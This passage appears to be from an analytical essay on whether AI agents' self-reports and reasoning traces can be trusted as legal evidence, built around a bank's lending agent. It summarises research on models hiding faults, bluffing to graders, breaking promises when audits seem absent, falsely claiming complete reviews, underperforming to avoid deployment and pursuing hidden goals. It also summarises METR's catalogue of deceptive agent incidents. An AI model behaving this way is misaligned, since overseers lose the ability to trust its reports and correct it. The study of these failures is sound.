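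Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The trace looked like an ordinary derivation, but measurements of the model's internal activity indicated that it had started from 4 and worked backwards to find steps that fitted. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of the total with a separate calculation, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one.

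An explanation written after an answer cannot have caused it. In the Contexto study, the models wrote their words before their reasons. The search program passed some of those reasons to later rounds, where they could have affected the model's proposals. So Pan and colleagues replayed 754 rounds, replacing the original reason with an unrelated one, filler text or nothing. None of these changes detectably affected which words the model proposed or how well they ranked.

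One explanation for unfaithful reasoning traces is that a model does many calculations in parallel, while a trace lists one sequence of steps. The model may recognise an answer from its training data while also calculating it, then write down only the calculation. In that case, deleting a step from the trace may not change the answer.

When a problem is too hard for a model to solve without writing out intermediate steps, the reasoning trace is part of the calculation. Baker and colleagues found that reading traces could reveal when models were cheating on their tasks, so even an incomplete trace can be useful for monitoring. Zaman and Srivastava warned that experiments with hints can exaggerate how unfaithful traces are. Barez and colleagues accept that traces are useful for communication and monitoring, and recommend testing how faithful they are on each kind of task.

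People give false reasons too, and courts still listen to them. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* replies that other evidence, such as official documents, can test a person's account, whereas users often accept a model's trace without such a check. The bank could test its agent more thoroughly than it could test a loan officer, because it can run the same application a hundred times with one detail changed, and no officer could decide it afresh each time.

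If the trace in the loan file gives the applicant's ethnic origin as a reason for refusal, that is a strong ground for investigation, but if it discusses only income and debts, that is weak evidence that nothing else mattered. The model may also not need written steps to refuse a short application, and then the argument about hard problems would not help the bank.

### Where self-assessments are informative

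The coding experiment that showed models' leniency also showed that they can judge code very well. A model achieved an AUROC of 0.99 in a new conversation, and GPT-5's verdict on the patch it had just written achieved 0.89, which is still far better than chance. A company that ignored such verdicts would lose useful information.

Stated confidence can also be accurate. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. They measured the probabilities the models assigned internally to each answer, not confidence written as text, like the bank's 0.96. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that for models trained on human feedback, written confidence was often better calibrated than internal probabilities on general-knowledge and science questions. Even the overconfident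 models in the Contexto study mostly gave higher numbers to their better guesses.

Most of these successes concern claims about the work itself. When a model reviews code, any bug is in the code it reads, and when it checks a factual answer, it may know the correct one. Failures are more common when a model explains its own behaviour, because the text in front of it may not show what caused its answer. The refusal letter and the credit file do not show whether the applicant's postcode changed the decision. The bank could therefore have good reason to trust its agent's check that the income figures add up, but much less reason to trust the same agent's "none used".

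### What a clean report proves

Suppose that 10% of an agent's decisions are faulty, and that it gives a clean report on 95% of the sound ones and 60% of the faulty ones. These figures are invented. In 1,000 decisions, the results would be:

| | Clean report | Adverse report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound decisions | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Faulty decisions | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

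Of the 915 decisions with a clean report, 60 are faulty, so a clean report lowers the chance of a fault only from 10% to 6.6%. Of the 85 with an adverse report, 40 are faulty, so an adverse report raises the chance to 47%.

The general formula, known as Bayes' rule, uses odds instead of percentages:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Before any report, the odds that a decision is sound are 900 to 100, or 9 to 1. A clean report has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 divided by 0.60, or about 1.6, which raises those odds to about 14 to 1. The odds that a decision is faulty start at 1 to 9. Faulty decisions get adverse reports 40% of the time and sound ones 5% of the time, so an adverse report has a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises the odds that the decision is faulty to 8 to 9.

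An adverse report is stronger evidence than a clean one because the agent often gives clean reports on both sound and faulty decisions but rarely gives adverse reports on sound ones. A clean report from this agent cannot be strong evidence, because even if the agent never criticised a sound decision, the ratio would be only 1 divided by 0.60, or 1.67. Clean reports would be more valuable if the agent missed fewer faults. To bring the chance of a fault after a clean report down to 1%, it would have to catch more than 91% of the faulty decisions instead of 40%.

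The AUROC scores from the experiments give a rough idea of where real models might fall. The next table assumes that ratings of sound and faulty work follow bell curves of equal width, that the company sets the pass mark so 95% of sound work gets a clean report, and that 10% of the work is faulty.

| Self-assessment | AUROC | Faulty work that gets a clean report | Chance of a fault after a clean report | Chance of a fault after an adverse report |
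|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, rated in a new conversation | 0.99 | 5% | 0.6% | 68% |
| Code, rated by GPT-5 as it wrote it | 0.89 | 46% | 5.2% | 54% |
| Gemma's confidence in Contexto | 0.72 | 80% | 8.5% | 31% |
| Qwen's confidence when guessing alone | 0.51 | 95% | 10% | 11% |

On these assumptions, the drop from 0.99 to 0.89 makes a fault about nine times as likely after a clean report. A judge or regulator who sees only the AUROC could easily miss this because the drop looks small.

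A reasoning trace that doesn't mention a prohibited factor can be treated the same way. Suppose traces mention the factor in 25% of the refusals it influenced, the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints, and never in other refusals. If the factor influenced 10% of refusals, a trace that doesn't mention it lowers the chance that it influenced that refusal only from 10% to 7.7%.

All these results also depend on how common faults are. If only 1% of decisions were faulty, a decision with a clean report from the first agent would have a 0.6% chance of being faulty, and one with an adverse report would have only a 7.5% chance. A company could then truthfully say that more than 99% of its decisions with clean reports were sound, but 99% of all its decisions would be sound anyway.

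Collecting more clean reports does not make up for a weak check, because each report concerns a different decision. If the bank's agent had the invented error rates and made 100,000 decisions, the bank would have 91,500 clean reports, about 6,000 of them for faulty decisions. Checking the same decision again could help, but only if the second check catches faults that the first one misses.

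## Does training teach models to report their failures or to hide them?

Training can teach either, depending on what is rewarded. If a grader rewards work that looks finished and cannot check all of it, a reassuring report can earn a higher reward than an honest one. Researchers have also trained models to admit faults, with good results in tests, but mainly for faults the model could recognise and was asked about. Models misjudge their work even without an incentive to do so, as the word-game results showed. A bad incentive biases those errors further towards reporting no faults.

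### How a reassuring report earns a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a person, a program or another model scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The software has only the score, not the reasons for it, so it reinforces everything in the attempt, including the closing report.

Suppose the provider of the bank's lending agent trains it this way, and the grader sees only the decision and the agent's note about it. The agent refuses the same application in two attempts. One note reads "Checked for prohibited factors: none used." The other reads "Did not test whether the postcode stands in for ethnic origin." The grader cannot tell whether the first attempt included a check, but it can see that the second left one out. If it scores the first attempt higher, the agent becomes more likely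 to write "none used" whether or not it has checked, even if nobody at the provider wants a misleading log.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their main example, an AI assistant installs software and can redirect error messages to where the human evaluator never looks. An evaluator who takes the absence of errors as a good sign will prefer the attempt that hid them. Lang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, whenever the behaviour that looks best to such an evaluator is not the best, it involves at least one of two faults. One is deceptive inflation, which makes the results look better than they are. The other is overjustification, which wastes effort on making a good impression, as a lending agent would if it ran pointless checks to make its log look thorough.

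### When a bluff pays better than an honest attempt

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out how large the reward for honesty has to be. In one of their experiments, small language models judged whether computer programs worked. A model could answer "correct", which earned a fixed reward *b* without any check. Or it could answer "buggy" and supply an input that made the program fail, which earned a reward *r* only if a checker confirmed the failure. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always pays *b*. If the model finds a working input with probability *p*, an honest attempt pays *p* × *r* on average. Honesty therefore pays better only when

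*p* × *r* > *b*

One model's inputs worked 73.5% of the time before reinforcement learning. If a bluff receives a reward of 1 and a failed honest attempt receives nothing, the reward for a successful honest attempt by that model must exceed 1 ÷ 0.735, or about 1.36, to make honesty the better choice on average. A reward of 1.2 would average only 0.88.

The rule predicted the results fairly well. Across seven combinations of model and task, no model ended up bluffing almost every time if honesty earned more reward at the start. When bluffing earned more, models usually stopped being honest. Some models that started just below the threshold recovered because training improved their honest attempts before they stopped making them.

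Rewarding the models for saying "correct" about working programs also made them more likely to say it about broken ones. When honesty earned only slightly more reward than bluffing, the code models' honesty first fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended. Training could affect a lending agent similarly, since "none used" is the right report for most refusals.

The models that collapsed could still tell good cases from bad ones. In a logic task with the same kind of reward, Bottman and Oblomkov used a simple classifier to read the models' internal activity, and it separated the two with an AUROC of at least 0.92. A clean report from a model trained like this is therefore poor evidence that the model found nothing wrong.

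Rewarding reports of faults much more heavily caused the opposite error. When the average reward for an honest attempt was three times that for a bluff, the two code models called about half of the working programs buggy. An agent trained that way would fill the bank's log with false alarms.

### Evidence from larger models

Those models were small, and their reward was designed to tempt them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The researchers trained copies of each version on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not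 use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader would reward. The same pattern appeared in a second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify regulatory reports. This was a single training run, and the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. But if the pattern is general, a bank that tests its agent in an obvious audit could overestimate the agent's honesty, because the agent may expect audits to reward honesty and everyday work to reward finished tasks.

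Models on the market also give misleading reports. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on twelve models to review every file in a collection of documents or code, then checked the transcripts to see which files they had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened everything. The researchers deliberately made the tasks demanding, so the rates would probably be lower on easier ones.

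Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders may have rewarded reports that sounded complete, but they did not test this. OpenAI has given a similar explanation for o3's false claims about its own actions. The company responded by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in the study came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

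It is also possible that no grader ever rewarded a false report. If the training tasks were easy enough, the model always did the work it said it had done, so nothing taught it the difference between finishing a job and saying it had finished. Its reports would prove unreliable only later, on long and tedious tasks, and the provider could still truthfully say that it never rewarded dishonesty.

### METR's count of deceptive incidents

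The evaluator METR has collected examples from outside such experiments. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that grew out of this work, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intentions.

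METR scores each incident on two scales, overreach and deceptiveness, which its *Progress Report* (2026) defines. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly exceeded the scope and boundaries the user intended, for example by breaking out of an isolated environment. Deceptiveness covers the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal evidence, such as lying to users or discouraging them from investigating a falsehood. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

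It would be wrong to conclude that agents deceive people in 25 out of 44 jobs, or even in 25 out of 44 incidents at work. The catalogue contains only cases of misconduct, and METR chose them from three sources:

- 24 came from public documents, nearly all of them Anthropic's reports on its own models, and METR believes most of these happened in real use
- 18 came from METR's own evaluations, where it picked the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating
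- 2 came anonymously from companies.

Companies could also redact private information or leave the project without any public notice, as METR acknowledges, so worse incidents may be missing.

The catalogue is better evidence of when agents deceive. METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete the task or appear to. One would expect this of models that had learned to earn rewards by appearing to succeed.

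No agent in the 44 incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs, so METR judged that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. That judgment is less reassuring now, because Smyth and colleagues report that in METR's later investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

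### Rewarding a separate confession

OpenAI has tried giving the model a second report to write, with its own reward. After the model answers, a message from the system asks for a confession. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the confession contains:

- every instruction and objective that the answer should have met, including implied ones
- an analysis of whether the answer met each of them
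- any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.

A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can turn themselves in, collect a reward and keep the proceeds.

The model could still try to fool whatever judges the confession. Barak and colleagues argue that it usually has no reason to, because admitting a fault is easier than sustaining a lie. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating earns more reward on average. When the model then writes its confession, denying that it cheated might also fool the judge half the time. But if it admits cheating, it can point to the line of code that cheats, which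 the judge can easily check. If the judge accepts this admission more than half the time, honesty earns more reward. In Bottman and Oblomkov's rule, confessions make *p* large, because the model can prove its own misconduct far more easily than it can do the original task.

An experiment with word counts supports the argument. The model had to write texts with sentences of set lengths, such as 12 words, then 18, then 12. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to exploit this by writing "(12)" after sentences of a different length. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of the answers with wrong sentence lengths. The same judge scored the confessions, yet these became more accurate, until they covered nearly all of the model's failures. In a letter from a chef trying tennis, for example, the model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)", then wrote in its confession that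 it had not met the counts.

The label and the confession are both self-assessments of the same sentences by the same model. The model gave a false label because it helped the answer score well, but told the truth in the confession, which was rewarded only for honesty. The bank's "none used" looks more like the label if the provider rewarded it together with the loan decision.

### What confessions leave out

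OpenAI designed tests to provoke misconduct, and in an average of 4.4% of cases the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess. Read literally, that is a share of all cases, not just those in which the model misbehaved. If the model misbehaved in half of all cases, it failed to confess to about 9% of its breaches, but if it misbehaved in a fifth, it failed to confess to 22%. A company that quotes such a figure should say which share it means.

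Most of the missed breaches came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not detect its own mistake. This is a serious gap for the bank, because an agent that marks applicants down for their postcode will not report a breach if it does not recognise postcode as a proxy for ethnic origin.

Results also differed between tests. When Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training, the model had become more likely to name its misconduct as the reason it had failed an objective. But it seemed to get worse on one test, in which it was told that a score above 50% would stop its developers from deploying it. This gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below the limit. A lending agent could similarly admit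 that a refusal was wrong without disclosing that ethnic origin was the reason.

The fixed format can also leave problems unreported. Barak and colleagues warn that a model might answer only the questions people thought to ask, whereas a reasoning trace can reveal problems nobody anticipated. The model also writes its own list of objectives. If that list leaves out avoiding stand-ins for ethnic origin, a confession can report full compliance without considering the postcode. OpenAI describes the method as a proof of concept, tested with relatively little computing power and data.

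### Practising on small mistakes

A cheaper method uses examples to teach models to admit false answers. For *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) wrote 385 school-level questions and used each in two examples, one with a correct answer and one with a false answer. In every example, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the reply was honest. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained the finished model further) on these 770 examples.

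The researchers then gave the model four long tasks, each with a hidden goal in its instructions and an order to keep it secret. In one, the model organised a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. Afterwards, they asked whether it had any hidden goals. The original GPT-4.1 always denied it. The fine-tuned version nearly always admitted it, and falsely claimed to have a hidden goal in at most 1% of cases. Under further questioning, the fine-tuned version revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none.

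This result is striking because the examples contained nothing about hidden goals. But after training, the model still pursued its hidden goals and evaded monitoring as successfully as before. Its admissions also described what it had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded, so they could not replace an event log.

The model could read its hidden goals in its instructions, whereas a lending agent that has absorbed a bias from old loan decisions has no written statement of it to read. Li and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to goals acquired in training, which a model may pursue without being able to describe.

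The wording of the questions mattered too. A multiple-choice question followed by more open ones worked best, while starting with an open question led to more denials. Questions about harm worked less well than questions about hidden goals. The way of asking also mattered in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026). Models that answered directly understated their harmful behaviour, and their answers had almost no correlation with what they did (0.04). Asking them to choose between two situations raised the correlation to 0.22, which is still weak.

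Honesty training can have side effects because both methods change the model that does the ordinary work, as *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out. After fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 followed its developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues also tried leaving the original model unchanged and questioning a fine-tuned copy about the original's transcripts. The copy was less effective, especially at recovering details, but still much better than the original.

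### What the bank would have to disclose

A log entry does not show how the model that wrote it was trained. If the bank wants a court or regulator to give "none used" extra weight because of honesty training, it has to show what the provider rewarded, including whether the reward for the report was separate from the reward for the decision. It also has to produce the exact question the agent was asked, since the wording affects what a model discloses.

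The error rates have to be measured on the agent's own model, because they differ widely between models. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked models about traits such as inventing citations. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed to four traits in 17.5% to 20% of the relevant answers, although nobody had trained it to have them. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%.

That difference greatly affects what an adverse report proves. Suppose one decision in ten is faulty and an agent admits 80% of its faults (both figures are invented). If it also admits a fault in 20% of sound decisions, an admission has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 31%. If it does so in only 2.5% of sound decisions, the ratio is 32 and the chance rises to 78%. After a clean report, the chance of a fault is between 2% and 3% in both cases.

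Later training can undo earlier training that taught an agent to report its failures. The provider might fine-tune the agent on only those of the bank's past cases that closed without a flag, because they look like the successful ones. Or employees might give poor ratings to decisions that come with an admission of failure, since these take longer to process. Either choice would discourage the agent from admitting failures.

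Fewer admissions would not show whether this had happened. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning trace. Other tests support OpenAI's view that Astra behaves better, but a monitor that relied on reasoning traces would raise fewer flags whether a model behaved better or disclosed less. The bank could tell the two apart by testing each new version of its agent on refusals that the bank already knows are discriminatory.

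## Why might a company prefer reassuring logs?

A company has good reasons to prefer clean reports, which need no further work. An adverse report takes up an employee's time, may delay a decision and can later serve as proof that the company was warned. The company can get more clean reports without falsifying anything, through ordinary decisions about how the check works and what the software keeps.

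### Five ways to get more clean reports

The agent from the earlier example gives a clean report on 95% of sound refusals and 60% of tainted ones. Suppose it refuses 10,000 loans and 1,000 of those refusals are tainted. The table shows the effect of five changes, each made on its own. All the figures are invented.

| Change to the check | Clean share of the reports on file | Tainted refusals with a clean report | Chance that a refusal with a clean report is tainted |
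|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 600 | 6.6% |
| A more lenient model does the checking | 97.2% | 900 | 9.3% |
| The question is narrower | 94.8% | 750 | 7.9% |
| The threshold for an adverse report is higher | 97.3% | 820 | 8.4% |
| The software repeats a failed check up to twice | 99.3% | 936 | 9.4% |
| The software deletes adverse reports | 100% | 600 | 6.6% |

The bank refuses the same 10,000 people in every row, and the same 1,000 refusals are tainted.

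Each change could have an innocent motive. The bank might choose a smaller model to save money, or have the agent check its refusal in the same conversation, where GPT-5 judged its own code more leniently. It might also compare several models and pick the one that reports the fewest problems, because it assumes the others are oversensitive.

If a company asks the agent a narrow question, such as "Does this decision cite sex or ethnic origin?", the agent can truthfully answer no even when the refusal depended on the postcode.

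If the model scores its concern from 0 to 100 and the software records an adverse report only when the score exceeds a set limit, the choice of limit matters. At the original limit, 450 of the 850 adverse reports concern sound refusals, and the employees who read them will complain. If a manager raises the limit, only 270 adverse reports remain, and two-thirds of them are correct. That may be a sensible use of the employees' time, but 220 more tainted refusals pass without an adverse report.

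Repeating the check until a report is clean does the most damage. Engineers often program software to retry a failed step, because many failures are temporary. If the software treats an adverse report as a failure and stores the first clean one, a tainted refusal gets three chances to pass, each with a 60% probability. About 94% of tainted refusals will pass if the attempts are independent. The effect would be smaller in practice, because a model tends to repeat its answers. The bank could instead require all three reports to be clean. The chance that a refusal with a clean record is tainted would then fall to 2.7%, but employees would have to review about 2,070 refusals.

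Deleting adverse reports removes the record of 400 tainted refusals that the agent had caught, but leaves the clean reports exactly as informative as before. The bank could then truthfully say that every report on file is clean, although in the EU it would risk a fine for supplying misleading information if it said this to an authority.

A federal court in California addressed selective results in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* (2025), where one side planned to use an AI-driven investigation as evidence. In *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking,'* Cox and Dabdoub (2026) report that the court ordered that side to hand over all the prompts and outputs its investigators and witnesses had used, including failed attempts. The court reasoned that a party supplying "the numerator" must let its opponent see "the denominator". The applicant's lawyers could make the same argument about the checks the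 bank set aside, but only if the bank still has them.

### When courts accept a programme at face value

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist at Berkeley, studied how American employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s. The laws banned discrimination but gave little guidance on how to prevent it, so employers created anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and formal staff evaluations. In *When organizations rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found that these measures became symbols of compliance, first inside companies and later in court. Judges increasingly treated the existence of a procedure as a sign that the employer had not discriminated, without asking whether it worked.

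Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, examined who won in such cases, using a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students had recorded how the judge treated each procedure. For every procedure that a judge accepted without scrutiny, the employee's odds of winning anything were about two-thirds lower. With one such procedure, an employee who otherwise had an even chance would win something about one time in four. The odds were only slightly lower than that when a judge had examined the procedure and found it adequate. Judges accepted almost twice as many procedures without scrutiny as they examined and approved.

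Krieger and colleagues describe *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), in which the employer's policy was for staff to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, who in this case was the alleged harasser. The court acknowledged the flaw but ruled for the employer, remarking that "any reasonable policy will do". The court in *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986) was more careful. The company said its rule against employing relatives had prevented a woman's promotion, but the court ruled for her, finding that the company had often ignored the rule for men and that the promotion would not have broken it.

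Krieger and colleagues could not tell from written opinions whether a procedure had persuaded the judge or the judge had cited it to justify a decision already made. But the link between procedures and rulings was about as strong in a group of cases where the law barred judges from drawing inferences in the employer's favour, which suggests that many judges drew them without noticing.

The study covers personnel procedures up to 1999, so it cannot show how judges will treat an agent's log. A log of 100,000 clean checks could plausibly appeal to judges in the same way, especially if the applicant has to prove discrimination. Judges examined the records closely in the British cases about shops and importers, but in those cases the defendant had to prove that it had taken care.

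American law often reduces a company's liability if it has an "effective" compliance programme, but companies can easily copy the outward signs of one, and courts find it hard to judge afterwards whether it worked. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec argued that this lets some companies profit from misconduct behind a programme that changes nothing. It also pushes honest companies to pay for procedures they don't need, because they would look careless without them.

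Krawiec did not claim that most managers are cynical or that all compliance programmes are useless. Krieger and colleagues cite research showing that some measures work, such as hiring goals for which someone holds the company accountable. But an agent's self-assessments are much cheaper to produce than the training courses and ethics codes Krawiec was writing about, so companies have even less reason to stop producing them if they don't work.

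### What American prosecutors ask

The US Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) helps prosecutors decide how to treat a company under criminal investigation. It directs them to ask whether the company's compliance programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. It also instructs them to find out whether the programme is merely a "paper program". Blikshteyn, Newman and Issar (2026), in *AI and Corporate Compliance*, still treated the 2024 version as current in March 2026.

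Prosecutors may ask whether a company tests that its AI works as intended, what standard of human decision-making it compares the AI with, and how quickly it can correct a bad decision. They may also ask how it measures the "accuracy, precision, or recall" of its data analytics models. For the bank's check, precision is the share of adverse reports that are right, and recall is the share of tainted refusals that receive an adverse report.

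A company can give a very misleading impression by quoting only one of these figures. When the bank's software repeats failed checks, about 65 adverse reports remain, and all but one are correct. The bank could cite 98% precision, but its recall would be only 6%.

Under the guidance, one offence does not prove that a programme was ineffective, and prosecutors should treat the programme's own discovery of misconduct as a strong sign that it was effective. An adverse report that an employee read and acted on could therefore help a company more than thousands of clean ones. Most lending discrimination cases are civil, so the guidance would rarely apply to the bank, but a financial supervisor could ask the same questions.

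### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States that passed official emissions tests but exceeded the limits on the road. Regulators ran the tests on a dynamometer, a set of rollers on which a car follows a published sequence of speeds. The Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* explains that the software detected this sequence and turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Engineers later made the software monitor the steering wheel too, because nobody turns it during a dynamometer test.

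The laboratory readings were accurate, but they didn't reliably show how much the cars emitted on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University revealed the difference in 2014 by using portable equipment to measure emissions while the cars were being driven. A later settlement required Volkswagen to test its vehicles in use with the same type of equipment. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the agency also began screening for software designed to cheat emissions tests.

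As the experiment with OpenAI's o3 suggested, an AI agent could likewise behave well in an obvious audit and badly in everyday work.

The comparison fails on intent, because Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to cheat. Volkswagen admitted, in a statement of facts agreed with the Department of Justice, that engineers had objected in 2006 and that a supervisor had told them to go ahead and not get caught. A language model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone wanting it to, and the company may not know. The bank could also make its five changes without planning to deceive anyone. An applicant who sued over them would probably find no order to cheat, and would have to argue that the bank was careless.

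The fault would also be harder to find than excess nitrogen oxide emissions, which a device in an exhaust pipe can measure on a single drive. The applicant's lawyers could not detect discrimination from a single refusal letter, so they would need to compare many decisions or run the agent again.

### The pressure to keep less

Volkswagen's records also became a danger to the company. In 2012, engineers used a document to explain the software to two supervisors, who each told them to destroy the document. Volkswagen later agreed to plead guilty to obstruction of justice for destroying documents related to the scheme. A company that deletes records on a routine schedule, before any dispute is foreseeable, usually does not break that law.

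American companies have a strong reason to prefer reassuring logs because a claimant can ask for an agent's logs in discovery, the stage before a civil trial when each side can demand relevant material from the other. *Your Agent Transcripts Are Discoverable, and Legal Never Signed Off*, an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, recommends keeping the record of an agent's actions for at least a year and its reasoning traces as briefly as the company can manage. For the riskiest tasks, it suggests storing no reasoning at all.

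A company may worry that a lawyer will quote a trace selectively. Suppose a bank's agent writes about an applicant, "Address suggests a recent immigrant. Not a permitted factor, so disregard." The second sentence is reassuring, but the applicant's lawyer may read only the first to the jury.

Some of this advice is sensible, because traces can contain a lot of personal information and the record of actions is usually better evidence of care. But a trace that mentions a prohibited factor may be the only sign in the file that something went wrong. If the bank deletes traces after two weeks and keeps "none used" for seven years, its older files will still contain the reassurance but not the trace that might contradict it. The bank would already have deleted the trace by the time the applicant complained, after three weeks.

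Once a company can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, it must stop deleting relevant material. But under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can tell the jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of them. That intent is hard to prove when the company deleted the records under a schedule it set years earlier and applied to everyone. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum will make early deletion harder for high-risk systems, but a provider may still try to design its agent never to log the trace.

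The Department of Justice tells prosecutors to ask what deletion settings a company uses for employees' messages and why. A company would find the same question about reasoning traces awkward to answer honestly if it deleted the traces because an opponent might read them.

### Which AI records can opponents get?

American courts have begun to decide when people can keep their AI conversations secret. The two most important protections are attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice, and work-product protection, which covers material prepared for litigation. The main rulings of 2026 concern people preparing a case.

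| Case | What the opponent wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Heppner* (federal court, New York, February) | Documents a fraud defendant had made with Claude and sent to his lawyers | Not protected |
| *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil* (federal court, Connecticut, May) | Prompts an expert witness had used to select documents | Disclosure ordered, but on hold in July pending review |
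| *Tate Group v. Legacy* (Texas Business Court, June) | A company principal's ChatGPT conversations about the case | Protected, except for documents shared with ChatGPT |
| *Assini v. Hayward* (New York state court, June) | The prompts and outputs of a man representing himself | Protected |

Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) reconciles most of these decisions by concluding that a party can use AI privately to prepare its case, but its opponent can examine AI that helped produce the evidence. *Heppner* fits less well, because the defendant was also preparing for a case. He had acted without a lawyer's direction, and Claude's privacy policy stated that what users entered was not confidential. The Texas court distinguished the case because a broader state rule applied. These are all trial-court decisions, and appeal courts may disagree with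 them.

Neither protection ordinarily covers routine business records such as the bank's operational log, where the agent wrote "none used" while deciding a loan, before there was any dispute. Sending a copy to the bank's lawyers would not change that.

If those lawyers asked the agent to explain the refusal after the complaint, so that they could prepare a defence, the explanation might be protected. The bank would probably lose that protection if it used the explanation as evidence. The bank should also keep the prompts of any expert it hires. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that a district judge treated the prompts an expert's team had used to choose documents as part of the basis for the expert's opinions, and that nobody had kept a complete record of those prompts.

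The bank could also have its lawyers run the tests of its agent to try to keep bad results secret. In *Concord*, prompts stayed protected when lawyers had written them and no testifying witness had used them. But if the bank keeps a test secret, it cannot also present that test as proof of care.

### Should the law protect candid self-criticism?

If opponents in a lawsuit can use every adverse report, a company has less reason to ask its agent difficult questions. Some American courts have tried to address this problem for human reviews with a "self-critical analysis" privilege. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a court denied a patient's side the minutes of staff meetings about the quality of care, reasoning that doctors would not speak frankly if their words could appear in a lawsuit.

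Other courts have been sceptical. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court ordered a shipping company to disclose the minutes of its safety committee. It reasoned that companies have plenty of reasons to review safety anyway, including to avoid accidents and lawsuits. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to create a privilege for academics' confidential reviews of a colleague who alleged discrimination, partly because the reviews might contain evidence of that discrimination.

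Protection from lawsuits would affect only the people who choose an AI agent's questions, thresholds and deletion schedule, since the agent itself doesn't need it to be frank. Those people might well become more willing to look for faults, but the protection would seriously harm claimants. The refused applicant may have no other evidence of what happened, and the family in the boiler case would lose the warning that showed what the firm should have known. A company could also hide its adverse reports while relying on its clean ones, unless the law forbade that.

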